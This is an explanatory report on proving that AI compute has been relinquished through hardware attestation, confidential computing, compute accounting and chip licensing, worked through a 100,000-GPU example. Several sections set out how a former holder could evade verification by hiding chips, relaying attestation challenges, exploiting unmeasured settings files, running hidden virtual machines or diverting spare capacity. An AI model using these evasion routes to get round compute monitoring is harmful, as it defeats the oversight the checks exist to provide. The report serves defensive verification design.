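# Hardware attestation and on-chip controls as proof that AI compute has been given up

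## What must be shown when AI compute changes hands

Hardware attestation and on-chip controls are security features in the processors that train and run artificial intelligence, or in devices beside them. With attestation, a chip sends a signed report of its identity and the software it started with. On-chip controls stop or slow a chip unless certain conditions hold. Cloud companies wanted attestation so that customers could trust them with private data, and people who work on export rules took up both features as a way to track chips sold abroad. The chips might also supply part of the proof that others will want when a company or a state says it has given up its AI computing power.

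The computing power used for AI, or compute, comes mostly from accelerators (AI chips), which are processors such as Nvidia's H100 designed for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Operators join thousands of them by fast links into a cluster that can work on one model. Many proposals for governing AI concentrate on this hardware because chips, unlike trained models and algorithms, can't be copied onto a drive. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) adds that large training runs are detectable because they draw a lot of power, that governments can restrict access to advanced chips, and that operations can be counted. The supply chain is also narrow. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes them on machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds, as MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of a proposed treaty points out. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research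 Institute, is an American group that wants to halt work on superintelligent AI. The full draft of the treaty, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025), lists "relinquishment of AI hardware" among the measures its council could impose on a state that broke the rules.

### The parties, and an example

The former holder is the company or state that says it has given up the compute. The new custodian receives the compute and should then be the only party able to direct it. The verifier checks the evidence.

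Suppose a company hands 100,000 accelerators to an international body. Each does about 10^15 operations a second, roughly the working rate of an H100, so together they do 10^20. According to Ansari, a 2023 US executive order set a reporting threshold for cloud providers at clusters above that rate with fast networking, until a new administration revoked the order in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act applies extra duties to models trained with more than 10^25 operations in total. At full speed, the company's 100,000 chips would perform that many in 10^5 seconds, a little over a day.

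The international body needs to know what it has received, and a rival state may need to know just as much. If the company is American, China will want to know whether the United States has really lost the use of these chips before giving up any of its own. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025) describes this as a prisoner's dilemma in which both sides would prefer mutual restraint to a race, but neither will hold back unless it can detect the other's cheating. It notes that states agreed to the Chemical Weapons Convention only after they had solved the problem of verifying it, which took decades. Scher and colleagues expect China and the United States each to assume that the other is hiding chips. Their draft treaty therefore has each country run its own verification, and gives both countries everything the treaty's technical body collects.

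The rival is also in a weaker position than the custodian, which can open the crates. The rival has to rely on inspections, intelligence or messages from the chips. It may not trust the custodian either, particularly if the custodian is based in the former holder's country and employs its engineers. In that case the custodian also has to provide proof. Engineers already separate these roles. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) describes an internet standard for attestation in which an "attester" supplies the evidence, a "verifier" appraises it and a "relying party" acts on the result. In the example, the chips would be the attester, an inspectorate might be the verifier, and China would be the relying party.

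### Three claims in one word

Saying that compute has been "relinquished" involves three claims, and each needs its own evidence. The custody claim is that the custodian has the accelerators on the list. The control claim is that only the custodian can direct what they do. The completeness claim is that the former holder kept no other usable accelerators.

The receiving body can have custody of the chips without having full control of them. For example, all 100,000 chips could reach its halls with matching serial numbers, but the company's engineers could have left a remote-management account open on the servers. They could then start jobs or shut the cluster down from their old offices, and an inspector walking the aisles would find nothing wrong.

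A company can also give up control of its chips while keeping physical possession of them. It replaces every password and key with the custodian's and keeps no copies, so nothing runs without the custodian's approval, but the chips stay in the company's building. Its guards still control who enters, and its technicians can spend as long as they like alone with the hardware. This arrangement is plausible because moving a large data centre is slow and expensive. If Anyone Builds It's *Article V Chip Consolidation*, a set of notes on a draft treaty, would let large data centres stay where they are, in private ownership, under monitoring.

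A transfer can also meet the custody and control requirements but fail on completeness. The company might have owned 101,000 accelerators, genuinely handed over 100,000, and put the other 1,000 in a warehouse. Together, those 1,000 chips can do 10^18 operations a second. They would reach the European threshold of 10^25 operations in 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days, and at half speed in about eight months. Keeping about 1% of its chips would therefore let the company train a model that European law presumes to have "high impact capabilities".

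A cluster of that size can also be hard to find. The notes from If Anyone Builds It rate data centres with 100,000 chips as easy to find and those with 10,000 as probably easy. They call it unclear at 1,000 chips and expect it to become quite difficult below 100. Some leftover chips are tolerable, since the same notes estimate that 16 H100s would need a week to do 10^22 operations and two years to do 10^24. The draft treaty sets its limit at clusters of that size. In practice, then, completeness means that the former holder kept less than an agreed amount. That amount would have to fall over time, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. On the trend that Scher and colleagues cite, the number of operations needed falls each year to a third of what it was the year before.

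Completeness differs more fundamentally from the other two claims because it requires showing that something does not exist. A former holder can show that a chip exists by producing it, but showing that there are no others takes a great deal of evidence of different kinds, as Harack and colleagues stress. Perfect reports from all 100,000 chips in the example would not reveal the hidden warehouse. But the supply of chips is finite, so the more of the known supply a verifier can account for, the less room there is for a secret stock, unless chips are also being made in secret. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) therefore proposes locating the chips at some starting date, through declarations and inspections or by watching the factories, and monitoring them from then on. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for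 AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes unique identifiers, a registry and a recorded chain of custody for the most advanced chips. A registry would also help with custody, since older boards with copied serial plates can look much like the genuine ones.

Technical work on verification often doesn't address undeclared compute. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), for instance, proposes recording all the traffic in and out of a known data centre, and puts undeclared compute "fully outside" its scope. That is a reasonable way to divide up research, but Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, argue that a party set on hiding a violation will choose the route where detection is least likely, so the whole scheme is roughly as strong as its weakest part. Suppose a verifier has a 95 per cent chance of catching a false control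 claim and a 20 per cent chance of finding a hidden warehouse. A sensible cheat would rent the warehouse, and the verifier would have a 20 per cent chance of catching them.

### Possession, operation and veto

The control claim must be divided further, because a party can have power over a chip in more than one way. Possession means physically holding the chip in one's own building, behind one's own locks. Operation means deciding what it computes. Veto means being able to stop the chip from running.

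Ordinary cloud computing already separates possession, operation and the power to cut off access. A customer who rents accelerators can operate them from another continent without possessing them, while the cloud company possesses them and can cut the customer off. Legal ownership is also separate, and is weak evidence of any of the three. Under the treaty that If Anyone Builds It annotates, the owner of a small cluster might have to move it into a larger monitored data centre but could keep using it remotely. Someone else would then possess the cluster, but the owner would still own and operate it. That may be enough for monitoring, but the owner would not have relinquished the compute.

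A veto is the easiest of the three to overlook, because a party that holds one but never uses it leaves no trace. Harack and colleagues recount that the United States once considered giving Pakistan technology for tighter control of its nuclear weapons, but Pakistani officials feared the equipment might let Washington block their use. They add that no approach available at the time could settle the doubt. A custodian that receives 100,000 chips has the same worry about a hidden off switch. A rival state might worry too, for instance if the custodian was supposed to use the chips for everyone's benefit.

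Vetoes can also arise by accident. In some designs, a chip needs a signed permission, called a licence, to keep working. If five parties must all approve each licence, any of them can stop the chips by refusing, and Harack and colleagues observe that if one party's key were destroyed, no further licences could be issued. A verifier can also learn of every licence without having a veto. Baker and colleagues sketch an arrangement in which the inspected state issues its own licences and the verifier only watches the machines that issue them.

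To relinquish compute fully, the former holder must lose possession of it, the ability to operate it and the power to veto its use, all together. Who should hold the veto afterwards, including whether anyone besides the custodian should, is a political choice.

### Firmware, keys and the first link in the chain

Whether the former holder can still operate a chip or veto its use depends largely on the firmware, the chip's lowest layer of software. Firmware starts the chip, sets it up and passes work to its arithmetic units. Whoever chooses the firmware can change which instructions the chip accepts, so firmware is a natural place for a back door.

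Chip makers protect firmware with digital signatures, which rely on pairs of very long numbers called keys. The owner keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. The owner computes a signature from a message and the private key, and anyone else can use the public key to check the signature against the message. The check fails if even one character of the message has changed, and in practice nobody can produce a signature that passes without the private key. A valid signature therefore shows that someone with the private key signed exactly this message, but it doesn't show who, because a thief with a copy of the key can produce equally valid signatures.

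Secure boot applies this check each time a chip starts. The chip first runs a short program that the factory fixed permanently in its circuits. The program loads the firmware, checks the maker's signature on it with the maker's public key, and halts if the check fails. The firmware can then check the next layer of software in the same way. All of these checks depend on the root of trust, the small part of the chip that holds its secret keys and checks everything it loads afterwards. If an attacker has altered the root of trust, passing the later checks doesn't show that the software is genuine.

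The chips run only firmware signed with the maker's private key, which the maker guards. Each chip also has its own private key, stored in its root of trust, which it can use to sign statements about its state. Remote attestation depends on the chip's key. A former holder that extracted this key could forge that chip's reports, while one that could use the maker's key could produce new firmware that every chip of that model would accept.

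This leaves a gap in the example even after an honest delivery. The custodian has the chips and has changed all the passwords, but the chips still accept any firmware with the maker's signature. According to Baker and colleagues, the maker normally approves firmware, and it "may be feasible" to pass that authority to a verifier by revoking the old key. Until that happens, the control claim depends on the maker's good behaviour and on the custodian's care over what it installs. The same mechanism is of little help when a chip's owner won't cooperate. Scher and colleagues point out that owners could decline to update their firmware. In that case, new rules would not reach the 1,000 accelerators in the warehouse.

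### Designs for other problems

Few of the designs in this field were made for handovers. Much of the current activity comes from export control. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require exported AI chips to have a mechanism for "reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted" (quoted in Rehman, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, 2026). Nvidia has said it will make certain overseas cloud providers verify where its chips are (IANS, *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips*, 2026). Confidential computing, the other main source of designs, uses isolation and encryption in the hardware so that a customer can run work on a cloud company's machines without exposing it to the company.

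Both settings are simpler because the party seeking proof trusts the chipmaker. An exporter worries about what a buyer will do with new chips, and a cloud customer distrusts the company that runs the machines. In a handover, the suspect is the previous holder, who had the chips for years and could have opened them, copied their keys or swapped parts. The previous holder may also have influence over the chipmaker, as a large customer or as the government whose laws the chipmaker must follow. The holder may even be the chipmaker, since some companies, such as Google, design their own accelerators.

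Harack and colleagues describe a related problem when two parties that distrust each other inspect the same hardware. If they test it privately in turn, each can suspect the other of tampering, and changing the order does not help. They suggest a joint facility where both sides examine the hardware together. That could help with chips that arrive from now on, but it cannot rule out tampering during the years when the former holder had sole possession of existing chips.

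The aims can even conflict. A government that controls exports succeeds if it can switch off a chip after it has gone abroad. But if that government is also the chip's former holder, or can give orders to the former holder, that ability means it still holds a veto over the chip's use.

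## The case for letting chips report on themselves

Attestation avoids the conflict over off switches, because reading a chip's report does not let anyone shut the chip down. Companies also already use it more than any other on-chip feature, so it is a sensible place to start.

### Reports that already exist

Nvidia has built attestation into its data-centre GPUs since the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and supplies software for collecting the reports. A custodian that took over such chips could collect reports from them on the first day, whereas many other hardware proposals need new chips or devices first.

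Commercial demand pays for much of the development of attestation, which is part of confidential computing. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) describes AI services from Apple, Google, WhatsApp and Tinfoil that rely on it. (TEEs, or trusted execution environments, are the isolated areas of a chip where confidential work runs.) In these services, an app on the user's device checks the server's report before sending any data, so the user doesn't have to take the company's word that its staff can't read the messages. An auditor could request a report in the same way. Gloria Z hopes inspectors can add a checklist to equipment that companies already want, which is easier than persuading them to install something that only costs them money.

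The method also suits large numbers of chips. Checking a report takes a few signature checks and a list of comparisons, so a verifier could automate the job for all 100,000 accelerators in the example and repeat it every week, which inspectors working by hand could not do. *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from the Trusted Computing Group, an industry standards body, describes cloud operators using attestation to keep counterfeit parts out of their fleets and to confirm that machines have received security fixes. Attestation would also help expose counterfeits in a handover, because a former holder who puts a copied serial plate on an old board still can't copy a private key it has never seen.

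Reports also reveal little about what a chip is being used for. They consist mostly of hashes, which are short numbers computed from a file. Changing the file changes the hash, but nobody can reconstruct the file from the hash. A rival state could therefore check which firmware a chip started with without learning anything about the models it runs.

*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea from firmware to the work the chip does. Its system, built on an H100 and an Intel processor, signs a statement linking an operation, such as fine-tuning a model, to hashes of its inputs and outputs. Training programs read their data in random order, which would normally produce a different hash each time, so the system uses a hash that doesn't depend on order. For common operations it added less than 11 per cent to the running time, and the verifier never saw the data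 or the model.

Baker and colleagues compare six approaches to verification and think that features inside the chips could ultimately leave the smallest margin of error. They also list unsolved technical problems and "severe security challenges", and say that insecure chips may need replacing. Adoption is patchy too. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI models in use, found only partial support for attested inference (inference means running a trained model), and only at one vendor. It also found that Anthropic and OpenAI do not document any confidential inference. It still judged that companies could meet a legal requirement within two or three years by adapting what they have.

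### One exchange with an H100

Nvidia has not published a full specification of its system. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) reconstructed much of it in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* by intercepting messages between the H100 and its driver, the software a computer uses to operate the GPU. A complete exchange runs as follows.

1. At the factory, Nvidia burns a private key into fuses on the chip. Every chip has a different one, and only a security processor inside the chip can read it. Nvidia also signs a certificate for the matching public key, confirming that it belongs to a genuine Nvidia GPU.

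2. Each time the chip starts, it checks its firmware by secure boot and then mixes its fused secret with hashes of the firmware to compute a second pair of keys, the attestation key. Different firmware would produce a different attestation key. The chip uses its factory key to sign a certificate for the new one.

3. The verifier collects a chain of five certificates, which leads from the attestation key through the factory key to Nvidia's own root certificate. The driver supplies the root certificate, and an attacker might have doctored the driver, so the verifier throws that copy away and uses its own.

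4. The verifier checks each signature in the chain and asks an online Nvidia service whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.

5. The verifier sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip has to include this number in its report, so nobody can pass the test by replaying a good report from last month.

6. The chip returns a report signed with its attestation key. The report contains 64 records, each with a hash of some piece of firmware or some setting, and it identifies the versions of the driver and firmware.

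7. The verifier downloads Nvidia's reference values for those versions, checks the signatures on them too, and compares them with the records. A single mismatch means that the GPU is not in the expected state.

The GPU's report is only half of the evidence, because a GPU gets its work from an ordinary processor (CPU). In Nvidia's system, the work runs inside a confidential virtual machine, a self-contained software computer whose memory the CPU encrypts so that even the server's administrators can't read it. The CPU, made by Intel or AMD, produces its own signed report on what it loaded. Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* describes a service that checks both reports together. The customer releases secrets to the machine, such as the key that decrypts a model, only after both reports pass.

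A cloud customer is usually happy to depend on Nvidia's servers to check a GPU's evidence, but a rival state might not be. Intel's own combined check still forwards that evidence to Nvidia, and Intel warns that the check returns an error if Nvidia's service is slow or unavailable. A verifier can do the comparisons on its own machines, but it still needs the chipmaker to supply reference values and news of revoked certificates. It depends even more on the chipmaker's root key, which is part of the question of who holds the keys.

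### Three generations of chips and what protection costs

Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin are successive generations of Nvidia hardware that differ mainly in how many GPUs a customer can protect as one unit. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) describe the first two in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*. On Hopper, a confidential virtual machine normally gets one GPU. It can have eight in certain servers, but the traffic between those GPUs is unencrypted. Blackwell also encrypts that traffic, for up to eight GPUs.

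Blackwell supports confidential computing across several GPUs, which answers part of an objection from Ansari, who wrote in April 2026 that this was not yet possible. The objection still applies to large training runs, which need hundreds or thousands of GPUs in many servers. With Vera Rubin, Nvidia has extended the protection to a full rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, and VentureBeat reports that the design encrypts every link among them. Nvidia says the rack is now in full production. The 100,000 chips in the example would fill about 1,400 such racks, so a verifier would still have to combine many separate reports. At a conference in June, Nertney and Gilson (2026) of Nvidia presented a way to protect work across several machines and described the difficulty of attesting dozens of GPUs, CPUs and switches as a single system.

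Confidential computing slows the chips down by an amount that depends heavily on the software. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) tested two language models on an H100 with confidential computing on and off. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) made the same comparison for a wider range of work on a server with eight Blackwell B200 chips. Nvidia tested the newer B300.

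| Hardware and work | Cost of confidential computing | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| One H100, inference | 15–17% less output | Wang and colleagues |
| One B200, inference, software as shipped | 34–39% less output | Asad and Grunseid |
| One B200, inference, improved software | under 1% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Eight B200s, inference, improved software | about 3% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Eight B200s, training | 10–13% | Asad and Grunseid |
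| B300 server, inference | 1–7.5% less output | Nvidia |

(Wang and colleagues give the H100 gaps as 17.7 and 21.1 per cent because they divide by the slower speed. The table divides by the normal speed.)

Almost all of the slowdown in confidential mode comes from moving work and data between chips, rather than from the arithmetic. A CPU passes work to a GPU in small packages, and Asad and Grunseid found that confidential mode adds about 12 microseconds to each. They built a test program that sent about 181 packages for every step of a language model, and each step took 2.4 times as long in confidential mode. When they bundled all the packages into one, the slowdown shrank to 4 per cent. Bundling does not help with traffic between GPUs, which the chips have to encrypt as they send it. Training involves a lot of that traffic, so confidential mode slows training more than it slows inference.

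For a custodian with 100,000 chips, a loss of 10 to 13 per cent in training would be like losing 10,000 to 13,000 of them. This assumes that the figure for one server holds for a large cluster, where the loss may be greater. Asad and Grunseid point out that on Blackwell, confidential mode blocks the fast direct route between GPUs in different servers. The data has to go through the CPUs instead, over an encrypted path that carried about 10 gigabytes a second in their tests. They did not measure how this affects training across servers.

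The reports add little overhead, since attestation normally happens once, at startup. A custodian might therefore be tempted to turn on confidential mode for the inspection and turn it off afterwards. Gu and colleagues note that a change of mode takes effect only when the GPU resets, so the report would then describe a session that had already ended.

### What a valid report entitles the verifier to believe

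Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists everything that comes out of a successful check. The list includes a match with the random number, the hardware model and an identifier for the device, the versions of the driver and firmware, a match with the reference values, and whether secure boot and the debugging facilities are on. It has no entry for the owner of the chip, the work the chip is doing or the hours it has run. If the verifier insists on secure boot and no debugging, a valid report supports this sentence:

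A device with the private key that Nvidia certified for this GPU answered the verifier's challenge. The device had started with secure boot on, debugging off, and firmware and a driver that matched versions Nvidia has published.

The sentence refers to "a device with the private key" because someone who extracted the key could answer from any computer. Nertney and Mandakolathur put sophisticated physical attacks outside the scope of the design. Whether a former holder could carry one out is a separate question. For now, we assume that the keys are safe.

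100,000 valid reports with different identifiers are strong evidence that 100,000 genuine GPUs exist and work, but weaker evidence that the custodian has them. A network can relay a challenge anywhere, so a GPU that the former holder kept could answer a challenge meant for an empty slot in the custodian's hall. Nertney and Gilson include relay and substitution attacks among the problems the industry still has to solve. The custodian can protect itself by sending the challenges from its own computers, over cables it has traced by hand. A distant rival state can't do that, and would need inspectors in the hall or some evidence of the GPUs' location.

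The chip's report supports the control claim by ruling out altered firmware, and confidential mode gives the custodian further protection. The company engineers who left a remote-management account open could use it to reach a small separate computer on the server's motherboard, which gives technicians almost complete access to the machine. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, a GPU in confidential mode blocks every route from that computer to a customer's data and passes on only basic information about the GPU's health. The engineers could no longer read or change the custodian's work, but they could still switch off the power. Gu and colleagues say that confidential computing doesn't address availability, and that anyone who controls the host machine can deny service at will. The former holder could therefore stop the custodian's work even though every report would be valid.

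Confidential computing fits best when the chips stay in the former holder's building. The former holder then acts as the cloud company and the custodian as its customer, which is the relationship the technology was designed for. The custodian could run its own software on the machines from abroad, check them by attestation and keep its work private from the people guarding the building. This would be a reasonable arrangement for the first months of a handover, but it would leave the former holder in possession of the chips and able to turn them off.

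### What a valid report leaves out

An attestation report describes how a machine started, so it can miss later changes. This is a small problem for the GPU's firmware, because the hardware prevents changes to it after loading until the next reset. The software in the virtual machine is more exposed. Gloria Z points out that an intruder who took over its operating system could replace programs or change settings after the launch without changing the launch measurement. Tinfoil narrows the gap by including in the measurement a settings file and a small program that runs first. That program enforces the settings, collects the GPUs' reports and adds the results to the signed evidence.

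The report also covers only what somebody chose to measure. Gloria Z recounts that the security firm Trail of Bits, which audited WhatsApp's design, stressed incomplete measurement as a source of vulnerabilities. A program can have the right hash and still take instructions from a settings file that nobody hashed. For example, if the custodian's job-scheduling program reads its list of authorised users from such a file, and an old company account is still on the list, the former holder could operate the chips through a scheduler that passes every check.

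Gu and colleagues also read every address in a 16-megabyte region through which the host computer communicates with an H100 GPU's control registers. Confidential mode hid nearly all of them, but 1,042 still returned values, and Nvidia has not publicly explained what they do. The team found that the chip and its driver encrypt the content of their messages but leave much of the information about the messages readable, and that an attacker could alter some of it to repeat, drop or reorder commands. An outsider can't rule out a back door by reading the documentation, though these findings don't prove there is one. A system with the messaging weakness can still produce a valid report.

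A match with Nvidia's reference values shows that Nvidia published the firmware, but not that the firmware is sound. If it has a flaw or a back door, every chip that runs it will still pass. The Trusted Computing Group says that a software hash is meaningful only when it is tied to something real, such as an audit, and that it gives no useful assurance if a state has compelled a cloud provider to install compromised software. One remedy is to publish the source code with build instructions, so that anyone can rebuild exactly the same program and compare hashes. A public log of every version in use would also stop an operator from quietly installing a special one. The custodian could do both for the software it writes itself, but not for the GPU's firmware, most of which Nvidia keeps closed.

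A report also covers only one deployment, not everything the chip does, which is probably the widest gap for the control claim. Gloria Z notes that the software managing a server could start a second confidential virtual machine for unmonitored work, and that neither machine could see the other. Nvidia assigns a whole GPU to one virtual machine at a time, so the second machine would have to use different GPUs or run at a different time. A chip could report to the custodian at 9 a.m., restart at 10 for a hidden job, and restart again before the next check. If the suspect party controls the software inside the virtual machine, it doesn't need to restart the chip. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tested evasions in which training ran as a second process beside the declared inference, using its spare capacity.

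Finally, as with the hidden warehouse, a chip that never reports leaves no trace in the results.

### The missing one per cent

Small gaps in reporting matter because the total computing capacity is large. Gloria Z imagines a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each doing 10^15 operations a second, where every report shows the chips fully occupied with permitted work but 1 per cent of the capacity is used for something else. That hidden capacity equals 100 GPUs, or 10^17 operations a second. It would take about 116 days to do 10^24 operations, the strict threshold in MIRI's draft treaty.

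The running example has ten times as many chips. One per cent of its capacity is 10^18 operations a second, enough to reach 10^24 operations in about 12 days, or a little over three weeks at half speed. This hidden capacity equals that of the 1,000 chips in the warehouse, though the custodian would pay for the electricity.

Ordinary breakdowns could hide a gap of this kind. The Trusted Computing Group warns that some machines in any large installation will fail attestation, and that one bad signal can cause hardware worth millions to be wrongly condemned. Suppose one chip in a thousand fails each round for innocent reasons, such as a faulty cable or a delay at Nvidia's service. In a fleet of 100,000, that is 100 chips, as many as in Gloria Z's example. A cheat can divert 100 chips and call them broken if the verifier ignores failures at that rate, but a verifier that treats every failure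 as a violation will accuse an honest custodian every week. A practical rule would be to remove each failed chip and keep it under seal until it passes or is scrapped in front of witnesses.

### Accounting for every chip-hour

The main proposal for closing the gap is compute accounting. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes it as collecting receipts for all the work done in a data centre and showing two things: that none of the work broke the rules, and that the receipts add up to the centre's total capacity. Baker and colleagues would have the chips log traces of their own activity for confidential analysis, with the hardware vouching for a certificate for each piece of work. If each certificate included the time used, the accounts for a month would look like this:

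> number of chips × hours in the month = hours in certified jobs + idle hours + unexplained hours

The 100,000 chips provide 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If 1 per cent of those hours are unexplained, they could hide 2.6 × 10^24 operations. To be sure that fewer than 10^24 operations went missing over a year, the verifier would have to account for all but about 0.03 per cent of the capacity, which is the output of 32 chips.

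Such precise bookkeeping is hard, partly because chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, as Scher and Thiergart explain. An operator might honestly declare a training run of 10^25 operations when the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. The difference of 5 × 10^24 is five times the treaty's threshold. A dishonest operator could falsely claim to have repeated calculations and use that time for other work. Counting hours avoids this problem, but a chip that runs a declared job at half speed still has half its capacity free for other work.

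Privacy also limits what chips can report. GPUs have built-in performance counters that record how hard each part of the chip is working, which would be very useful in accounting for compute. Nertney and Mandakolathur say that Nvidia switches them off in full confidential mode, because an attacker could use them to infer what the chip is doing. A handover design would need a coarser measure that could expose a second job without revealing what the first one is doing.

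A complete handover makes one part of the accounting easier, because the verifier only has to know whether the custodian authorised each job. Under an agreement that limits training, it would have to work out what each job was. The custodian could sign every job before it runs, and any chip-hour without a signature would be suspicious whatever the chip was doing. A custodian worried only about the former holder could manage this with its own scheduler and records. A rival state that also distrusts the custodian would still need to know what each job was, because the custodian could sign jobs on the former holder's behalf.

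Idle time also requires evidence, but a chip without power can't send any. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes a guarantee processor, which current GPUs lack. This separate secure processor would sit beside the accelerator and could confirm that the accelerator was idle or offline.

### Surprise tests and repeated work

Random challenges make false reports harder to maintain. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) proposes one that tests what is in a GPU's memory. The verifier fills part of the memory with random data. Later, without warning, it asks for a calculation in which each step determines which piece of data the next step needs, so the GPU can't prepare the answer in advance or split up the work. If the operator had moved the data elsewhere to make room for a hidden job, each step would take longer, making the answer late. Late answers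 can also have innocent causes, so the test can indicate a hidden job but not prove that there is one.

The deadline for answering a challenge depends on how fast an operator could refill the GPU's memory. A B200 has about 183 gigabytes of usable memory. Asad and Grunseid measured 10 gigabytes a second between CPU and GPU in confidential mode, and at that speed a refill would take about 18 seconds. A limit of one or two seconds would catch an operator who tried to restore the data from the CPU's side. Connections between neighbouring GPUs are far faster, so the verifier would have to challenge all the GPUs in a group at once.

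If a diverted chip can't pass a challenge in time, random sampling is good at detecting large diversions. With 1,000 of the 100,000 chips diverted, the chance that 300 chips chosen at random include none of them is 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent. If only 32 chips were diverted, a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one would take about 9,000 challenges. Computers can easily send that many, but the challenges interrupt the custodian's work, and each round produces some false alarms.

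Recomputation checks whether the receipts are true. The operator publishes hashes of its log of declared work so that it can't change the entries later. The verifier picks entries at random, and a separate protected machine repeats the work with the original model and data, without revealing either to the verifier. If the operator declared 1,000 chip-hours for a job and the repeat needs 600, it must explain the other 400. Gloria Z describes a version in which all encrypted traffic passes through a gateway and the auditor picks packets from the stream. Gloria Z adds that researchers have so far demonstrated such methods with a small model inside a CPU and still need to test them with the largest models.

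Recomputing declared work won't reveal work that the operator never declared. An operator could report truthfully on 99,000 chips, leave 1,000 out of the log and pass every recomputation. Adding up the chips accounted for in the log would expose the omission, but only if the verifier knows that the building holds 100,000. The two checks therefore depend on each other, and both depend on a trustworthy count of the hardware.

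The certificates could also help account for chips outside the building. Nvidia gives each GPU its own identity at the factory, so a list of the identities it shipped to the former holder would show 101,000 chips, while the custodian had received reports from only 100,000. The verifier still wouldn't know where the other 1,000 were, but it could ask the former holder to account for those particular chips, and an inspector could investigate answers such as "we sold them" or "they broke". This works only if the sales records are honest and complete, including purchases through other firms, and only for chips with such an identity, which many older accelerators lack.

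*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) describes a partial substitute for attestation on chips that lack a usable form of it. A program measures tiny differences in how long each part of a GPU takes to reach its memory. The pattern stayed almost unchanged through six hours of heavy use, and it distinguished an RTX 5090 from an RTX PRO 6000 without error. Those are different products, so the experiment didn't show that the program can tell two chips of the same model apart, though the paper cites earlier work that distinguished such chips. A custodian could use timings like these to check that nobody swaps a board after delivery. The timings give no information about the firmware, and the custodian has to have the chip running before taking the first measurement.

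## The case for chips that stop without a licence

A verifier might learn from sales records that 1,000 accelerators are missing, but the former holder could keep using them while their location was in dispute. Attestation can't prevent this, because a hidden chip never reports. With offline licensing, a chip runs only while it holds a signed permission for a set amount of use, and it stops when the permission runs out, wherever it is. The former holder could therefore lose the use of the 1,000 accelerators within weeks, even if nobody found them.

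An off switch that works by sending the chip a message would be much weaker, because the former holder could defeat it by blocking the message, for instance by keeping the warehouse off the internet. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* concludes that refusing to renew a licence is the only reliable remote off switch, because the owner controls what information reaches the device.

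Licensing also works on chips that nobody has recorded. A verifier using attestation to find missing chips needs a complete list of what the former holder bought, but a licensor needs only a list of the chips in the custodian's halls. The licensor issues licences only for those chips, so any other chip stops, including one bought through a front company.

A rival state could then check the licensor's work instead of searching a country for warehouses. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests that one state might prove to another that it has issued no licence for a device. The other state could then treat the device as switched off without inspecting it. Proving that no signature exists is harder than producing a signature, and Petrie and Aarne (2025) say in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that it would probably take evidence from every device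 that holds the private key. One way to get that evidence is for a verifier to watch the few machines that sign licences, which is still far less work than finding a warehouse.

A licence can make attestation compulsory. Scher and Thiergart suggest that renewal could depend on a chip reporting its activity, location or compliance with other limits, so a chip that didn't report would stop working when its licence expired.

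### A licence that firmware can check

In January 2024, reports by the Center for a New American Security and the RAND Corporation set out the general idea. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) worked out the simplest version that a chipmaker could deliver in a firmware update.

The licence is a small file containing the chip's identifier, a licence number and an allowance, and the licensor signs it with a private key. The allowance is a number of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. Petrie's sample licence grants 10^15 cycles, which last about a week at 1.7 billion cycles a second.

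1. The chip starts by secure boot. Its firmware contains the licensor's public key.

2. The firmware looks in the chip's permanent memory for a licence. The identifier must match the chip, so that one licence can't run a thousand chips. The licence number must be higher than any the chip has used before. The allowance must make sense (it can't be negative, for example), and the signature must be valid.

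3. If no licence passes, the chip sends an error message asking for one and does no computing.

4. If a licence passes, the chip permanently records its number, which makes the same licence useless next time, and adds the allowance to a counter.

5. The chip then works normally while the counter falls. At zero it halts and goes back to step 2.

The licence expires through use, not on a set date, so a chip that stays switched off can keep an unused licence indefinitely. But once the chip has loaded a licence, it loses any unused part of that licence when the power goes off. Expiry by date would need a clock that the owner couldn't tamper with, which Petrie and Aarne require for their own design.

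The scheme needs three security features. The chip must verify its firmware, or the owner could install a version without the licence check. It must also have rollback protection, which uses a counter that only goes up to block older firmware. Without it, the owner could install firmware from before the licensing scheme, which would pass verification because it also carries the maker's signature. Finally, the chip must have permanent memory that the owner can't rewrite, to hold its identifier and the record of used licences. Nvidia has publicly described firmware checks and rollback protection on the H100, and Petrie infers the third feature from the second, because the rollback counter has to be stored in memory of this kind.

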